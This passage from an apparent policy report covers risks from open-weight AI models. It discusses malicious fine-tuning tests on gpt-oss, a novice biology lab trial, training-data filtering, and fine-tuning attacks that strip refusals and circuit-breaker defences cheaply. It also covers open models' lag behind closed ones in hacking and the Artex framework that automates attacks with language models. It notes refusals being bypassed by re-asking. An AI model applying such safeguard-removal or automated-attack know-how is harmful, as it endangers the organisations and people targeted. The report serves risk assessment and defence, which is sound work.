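Weights stay in circulation for years, while the tools around them improve. OpenAI responds that it had already tried hard to raise the model's hacking scores. Besides its main training method, it tested several other approaches, including letting the model choose among several possible next steps. None of them added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model up to o3's level.

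Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were fairly small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, although earlier research had shown that splitting a job among several copies of a model can improve results. Someone could also add back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data.

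METR adds a case that OpenAI had excluded from the study. A biology start-up with more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. A person with few resources could then start from that improved model.

The hacking results give some reason to expect that gpt-oss could get better at hacking later. If it failed mostly because it managed time badly and gave up too soon, better software for planning and tracking long tasks might help it without any new knowledge of hacking. OpenAI's study is good evidence of what a strong team could do with gpt-oss in August 2025. A builder or a government could repeat the study later with newer tools, which would help defenders prepare.

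### From test scores to laboratory work

OpenAI's definition of High is about helping novices create biological threats, but its tests measure how well a model answers questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to the laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters turned off.

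The participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

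AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some skills, such as aseptic technique, may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

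The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the main result suggests, because so few people in either group finished. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it. At the actual, low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, though they make a fivefold improvement very unlikely.

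The trial gives some support to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The altered model was roughly as good as o3 in biology, and access to o3 and its competitors did not turn many novices into competent virologists. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do. It has no bearing on hacking, which is done on a computer and requires no manual laboratory skill.

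It also doesn't settle the question for newer models. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and they exceeded every expert score on its fixed sets of biology questions. Given the 2025 trial, those scores may not translate directly into laboratory success. But a trial with o3 doesn't establish the limit for GPT-5.5, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

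### What other builders publish

According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Safety practices are still uneven in 2026. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these findings and adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

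GLM-5.2's lack of refusals matters to casual users, who would have to find or make an altered copy of gpt-oss to get the same help. It matters less for the attacker OpenAI had in mind, who can remove refusals anyway. To judge the risk from that attacker, it is more important to know what GLM-5.2 could do after malicious fine-tuning, and no estimate of this has been published.

Other testers also found large differences in refusals. CAISI, the US government body that tests advanced models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, though GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models on biology requests that models should refuse when they come from the general public. The highest and lowest results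 were more than 90 percentage points apart.

Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3 in August. It held back the weights for security testing and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. This is closer to what OpenAI did, but the scores are for the model as Z.ai built it, so they don't show how much more capable an attacker could make it with further training. Meta also judged its own model when it said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds of Meta's internal framework.

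Chinese institutions can do this kind of work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in February, is a broad assessment of severe AI risks. But no common standard requires a builder to run such tests before a release or to publish the results. Much of the public evidence about GLM-5.2 came from outsiders, such as SaferAI and the security firm Irregular, after people could already download the model.

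## The Deep Ignorance experiment: leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make a published model. A builder can also try to make the attacker's work harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data so that the model never learned it. They came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research organisation that publishes open models.

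A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. Later training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights, so an attacker who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach it any biology.

### Attempts to protect finished models

Researchers first looked for ways to protect a model after pretraining. Some worked on "unlearning", which is supposed to erase a subject from a finished model. Others trained models to resist later changes. TAR, a 2024 method from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Circuit breaking, also from 2024, trains a model to scramble its internal processing whenever it deals with a forbidden subject.

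*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inventors of these defences often described models that withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence in 2024 and 2025, even the best failed within several hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Two of these later evaluations found that TAR both failed under attack and damaged the model.

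The gap exists partly because inventors trained their models against a narrow range of attacks. An attacker can vary the data, speed and length of fine-tuning, and a defence that withstands one version may fail against another. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge such criticisms but think it is far too early to dismiss the methods. Still, the evaluations suggest that a builder's own durability figure deserves little trust until someone else has tried to break the defence.

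### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues began with WMDP, a public set of test questions and scientific papers that experts assembled to study this problem. Its biology part covers background knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The group used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, then dropped those that were also common in ordinary biology papers, leaving 6,178 terms.

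In the first stage of filtering, a simple program searched every document for the listed terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the training data, including almost 92% of the roughly 410 million web documents. In the second stage, a small AI model classified the remaining documents by whether they were about hazardous biology. The group had trained this model on about 198,000 labelled examples.

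The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but around half of everything it flagged was harmless. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which helps explain why it flagged useful medical text. The second stage was meant to recover some of that text.

The group compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second stage and deleted every document the first stage flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part with more scientific text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part but used both stages in the final part, where it removed 4.96%.

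The group then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. All had the same design, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text, so differences in their scores should come from the filter. One training run took about five days on 128 data-centre chips, and a contract worth $476,000 covered the computing for all the pretraining runs. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing for a run. The filter would therefore cost a builder already training a model little, unless customers wanted the knowledge it removed.

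### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

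| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU, a broad knowledge test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

In the second version, both filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The multiple-choice result is less impressive because the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage, scoring 9 to 10 points above chance while the unfiltered model scored 18 above. Some of the remaining advantage may come from tricks for guessing answers that the group's cleaning did not remove.

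General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter by almost nothing. But the models were small, and even the unfiltered one had little knowledge of hazardous biology, so the experiment could not show how a filter would affect a model as capable as gpt-oss.

The group also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This was not clearly better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false papers still made the models familiar with the subject.

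### How much further training they withstood

O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking returned to its original score after a small amount of the same training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid the circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. Users who adapt a filtered model for innocent purposes are therefore unlikely to undo the effect of filtering by accident.

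The group concluded that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as earlier defences. It was still cheap to attack. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text the models had trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs about $50 in rented computing, and conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. That conclusion goes a little beyond the 2025 results, in which the scores had not fully recovered, but the price of computing would not stop an attacker from continuing.

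Finding the right text might be harder. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection of hazardous text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They had no evidence of how good the collection would need to be. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether the need for data is a serious obstacle.

In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper of AISI said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This was too strong, because the model's scores did rise with further training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, was more careful. It says the group did not expect the filter to keep working against an unlimited amount of good data, but hoped it would hinder people who have little of it.

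### Dangerous text supplied by the user

A model can also use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it by searching. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

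Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and no combination tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

In 2025 the group thought this weakness was limited, because anyone who could search for the text could read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) rejected that argument in an online post that autumn, writing that he had focused too much on chatbots. Although he can program, AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. Similarly, an agent could help someone who already has the dangerous papers but lacks the time or skill to use them. He now considers filtering insufficient for open models and worries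 that his paper painted "a too rosy picture".

The test may also exaggerate what an ignorant model could do, because it gave the model exactly the right abstract, which a real user would have to find among many others. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

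### Models of DNA and proteins

Models trained on biological sequences, such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins, also raise concerns because they could help someone design a dangerous virus. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. These models are usually open-weight and much smaller than leading language models.

The builders of Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues describe data filtering as the usual safeguard for such models. In November 2025, Black and colleagues reported that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure the filter's effect or how much of it the fine-tuning had reversed.

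Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, filled this gap in October 2026 using ESM-2, a family of protein models. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the versions trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much at predicting mutations in other proteins. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter barely affected predictions for some other viral families.

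Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one chip, or about $80. The cost rose with model size, so the safeguard might last longer in a much larger model. However, the group trained each model only once and tested only one design. They also measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, which isn't the same as measuring their ability to cause harm.

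Someone attacking a protein model can find data more easily than someone who needs expert papers, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. They found that the models learned little about a virus family from the proteins of other families, which is some reason to think data controls could help. A builder can leave sequences out of its own model, but it can't stop public databases from offering them. The databases, research funders or a government would have to restrict new sequences.

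### Why hacking is harder to filter

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. A model can't use general reasoning to work out what a laboratory found when it studied a particular virus. Other researchers filtered out insulting and otherwise harmful text, but their models did not reliably resist misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that producing such text requires no precise knowledge, so a model can relearn how to do it from almost any training data.

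Hacking depends on facts too, but much of it is programming, and defenders look for the same flaws as intruders. If a builder removes enough training text to make a model bad at finding flaws, the model will also be less useful to defenders and perhaps to ordinary programmers. A model can also test its ideas on a running program and learn at once whether they work, while a virologist has to wait for an experiment. This quick feedback makes up for some missing knowledge.

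Few customers would notice if a general chatbot knew less virology, but coding is one of the main things people pay for. A state worried about cyberattacks may therefore want to filter out much more training data than a builder will accept.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese builder of the Kimi models, has tried to separate the two skills. On October 24, 2026, it presented Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it planned to publish the weights by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and from later training exercises, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

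The filter thus lowered the model's score by about a tenth, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Like Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3, the comparison leaves out what an attacker could add by fine-tuning. O'Brien calls the results weak and fears that headlines about the curbs will make filtering look like a solution. Still, Moonshot gave up some ability in a model it wanted people to use, which a builder concerned only with benchmark scores would not have done.

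O'Brien hasn't ruled out a better filter for hacking. He had expected biology to be difficult to filter too, before he tried it. Casper and colleagues leave open how well filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones.

### Newer methods

Several groups have tried to improve on deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced hazardous knowledge more in larger models, at sizes up to 1.8 billion weights. This agrees with the results for proteins and is encouraging, because the models that worry governments are far larger.

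In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER*, filtering the training data and also interrupting pretraining with steps that pushed the model away from predicting the unwanted text. They used medical writing as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack on the Deep Ignorance models, the computing would cost $1,000. Many attackers could still afford that, but the amount of text required would be a bigger obstacle for those with little suitable material.

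Other methods keep the knowledge but control who can reach it. Maiwald and colleagues describe one that confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The builder can delete that part before publishing the model and offer the complete version to vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. This would help legitimate users, who otherwise have to retrain a filtered model just as an attacker would.

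*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a model that answers hazardous questions only when a special marker is present. The builder's server adds the marker for approved uses, and ordinary users can't insert it. This could suit a closed model, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model also controls the server.

### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. The group includes researchers from AISI, universities and Hugging Face. One problem is whether filters will work across many languages and in much larger models, which may learn a subject from fewer examples. Another is whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless text that a filter leaves in. There is also no defence that both survives fine-tuning and stops a model from using dangerous text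 that a user supplies.

Another concern is who decides what to remove. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can remove text about historical events or political views. Someone who alters a public collection of training text could also affect other builders' models without their knowledge. A government that required filters for text about biological weapons would thus support technology that it or another government could use against critics. The risk is greater if builders keep their filters secret.

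EleutherAI noted in 2025 that some builders mentioned filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much data they removed or what effect the filtering had. Without those details, it is hard to learn from failures. For example, OpenAI's filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal.

Researchers also lack a standard way to test whether a safeguard survives tampering. Existing test collections cover only some kinds of attack, and results from different groups are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose builder had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release. A government could order builders to filter their data today, but it would have no agreed way to test whether the filter had worked.

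## GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro: how far open models trail closed ones in hacking

Nobody has found a reliable way to publish a model that programs well but is useless to hackers. Governments can still prepare if they know how soon closed models' new hacking abilities will appear in models that anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of this delay, called the capability lag. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and concluded that they performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

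### Seventy short tasks

AISI ran two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 "narrow" tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in software, attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and 25 suit someone with one to three years in security. Another 19 need three to ten years, and the last eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

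GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same average success rate as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. The three models were also about equal at each of the four difficulty levels, so GLM-5.2's average doesn't just reflect success on easy tasks. But the test has only eight expert tasks, too few to show small differences at that level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

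AISI has 96 such tasks but used only 70 to compare the results with older ones. When it ran all 96 with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models. The lag therefore doesn't seem to result from the choice of tasks or the small budget.

### A simulated company network

A real intruder has to combine many such skills in the right order. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers spread over four parts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens and had to plan and carry out the attack by itself.

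GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models in hacking. The newest closed models were far ahead. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack.

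| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The headline figure of four to seven months thus describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasts because better software for managing long tasks could help a model that plans badly, without any change to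 its weights.

### Costs, refusals and limits

A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeating the same attack helps little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but the attacker could instead try 70 different targets and hope a few are badly protected.

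AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the prices the builders advertise for their own services, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

Refusals hardly hindered AISI's testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, and AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

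AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. An attacker might make that effort, though OpenAI's attempt to do so with gpt-oss improved its hacking only a little. But the simulated networks were easier targets than a careful company's network, because they had no defensive software or security staff responding to attacks, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The measured lag between two models can be accurate even if neither could break into a well-defended network.

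The study came too early to include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes assessed together later that month in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Other measurements give similar lags. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one hacking index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on this index. Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that open models trail further in hacking than in most other work.

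CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with a short lag, because if closed models improve a lot in four months, a model four months behind is also a lot worse.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similarly capable model without the safeguards.

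In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should catch up between August and November. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated the lag at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the April jump.

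In August, Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in early 2026, so it had not caught up. Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models of June. By December, open-weight models had matched the April jump, at least on AISI's simulated networks. Defenders had about seven months between the April models and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but only about five months after Mythos 5.

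*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports results from three new AISI ranges with stronger security than its older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These numbers are too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed the hardest range, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had.

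Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The model performed as well as one that Anthropic tightly controls, even though Moonshot had filtered Kimi's training data to curb its hacking skills.

AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. A stable lag is not very reassuring. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

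The value of the preparation time depends on how defenders use it, and software makers seem to have used it well. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws as a result.

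But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and a hospital may need much longer than seven months to replace old equipment. Many defenders also can't use the best closed models, and governments can make this worse. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, which left defenders abroad with less time to prepare.

In an independent evaluation, Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, did well on structured hacking tasks but was weaker than closed models at discovering and exploiting new flaws, the ability that worried governments about Mythos. Lawfare cited this evaluation in partial support of some critics' view that capable open models make limits on Mythos pointless. But the limits gained several months, and they would have been pointless only if nobody had used that time.

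A state that wants more time to prepare has little influence over how much it gets. Britain can ask Anthropic to give its defenders early access, but the preparation time ended when Moonshot, a company in Beijing, published its weights. Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish soon, but the shorter delay harmed organisations around the world that had not finished their repairs.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

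Attackers began using open models before those models caught up with Mythos. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A hacking framework is software that lets a language model operate hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step with little human help. Its usual purpose is to test an organisation's defences with the owner's permission. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's servers.

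Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention, can turn any large language model into a hacking tool (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). A developer posted it on GitHub in the summer of 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been using it since at least August. Some of them went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, they took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they broke into a cloud backup service and could reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

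The developer removed Artex from GitHub on October 8, but copies, altered versions and a commercial edition remained available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Deleting published model weights likewise leaves existing copies in place.

Press reports tie Artex to attacks elsewhere too. Greig cites a Wall Street Journal article that links the tool to hacks in Japan, and Martin mentions reports that it was behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

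On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of campaigns around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The targets included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. The FBI described Artex as one example of a broader shift towards automated attacks.

The NCSC does not think AI gave these attackers new abilities. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which for now makes them easy to detect. The frameworks helped the attackers because they are fast, cheap and thorough. The NCSC points out that a forgotten key that once might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

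### Which models the attackers used

The best evidence against open-weight models comes from the FBI's alert on Artex. Analysis of attackers' control panels showed that the attackers used Chinese models most, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable, fairly cheap, and rarely refuse requests framed as security testing. The FBI gave no percentages, and it described the South Korean and cloud backup attacks without naming the models used.

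Attackers can also use an open-weight model without downloading it. Artex connects to outside model providers, so many attackers may have rented DeepSeek as a hosted service. The company running that service could have monitored them and closed their accounts. Publishing the weights still matters, because an attacker who loses an account can rent the same model from another provider or run it privately.

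Other attackers used closed models. Artex also works with Claude and GPT, and the NCSC mentions resellers alongside open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a case from Anthropic's reports in which a state-sponsored group turned Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into an automated attack platform. A reseller makes such misuse harder to stop because the builder sees the reseller's account and not the person using it. The builder can still close the account once it notices the misuse.

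Nobody has published reliable figures for how many attacks used open-weight models and how many used resold or stolen access to closed ones. Victims can see the traffic on their networks, but it usually doesn't reveal which model produced it. Anthropic can count misuse of Claude but not of DeepSeek, and Mishcon de Reya suspects that skilled attackers choose open models partly to avoid such monitoring. The Artex control panels are also a skewed sample, because researchers can examine only the ones they find, and careful attackers hide theirs.

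These gaps make it hard to say how many of the attacks would have happened without open weights. Some attackers would have bought access to a closed model from a reseller, at a higher price and with more risk of losing it. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights can't have started the rise, which began in September, two months before Moonshot published them. The attackers also preferred cheap models, so a good framework and a low price seem to have mattered more than having the most advanced open model. Attackers can do a lot of damage to poorly protected organisations with models well below the frontier, so AISI's lag doesn't measure when attacks will increase.

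### What open models do for defenders

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July when closed models refused to help it analyse a break-in. The Next Web reports that the network equipment maker Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that search code for flaws. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's 28 cents per task, a small company could also afford to test its own systems regularly, and the FBI now advises organisations to automate such tests.

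Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can, and he thinks builders should not publish dangerous abilities at all. Delangue has an interest in the argument because Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, but he has first-hand experience of an attack in which an open model helped.

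The NCSC is closer to Papadatos on the balance between attack and defence. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a defender's agent might accidentally shut down a hospital's records system. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. This concern applies mainly to agents that respond to attacks on a live network. An agent that searches source code for flaws can do much less damage because a programmer can check its findings before changing anything.

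There is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but little of it concerns open weights. Horne credited AI with the recent surge in repairs without saying how much of the work open models did. For most of 2026, defenders with access to Mythos or GPT-5.5 had better tools than any open model. Open weights mostly help defenders who lack such access, can't afford it, must keep their data private or run into refusals. There are probably many of them, especially outside the United States, but nobody has counted how many attacks they have prevented with open models.

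Open models also can't give defenders a head start, because attackers can download them on the same day. The builder of a closed model can give defenders access first, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. A long lag between closed and open models helps the defenders who get that early access. Other defenders gain nothing directly from the closed model and have to wait for someone else's patch or for an open model.

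## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a state wants uses that a builder refuses

The builder of a closed model can choose who gets it first and try to limit what customers do with it. In 2026 such limits led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and two courts have disagreed about whether it had the right to do so.

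### The contract and the ultimatum

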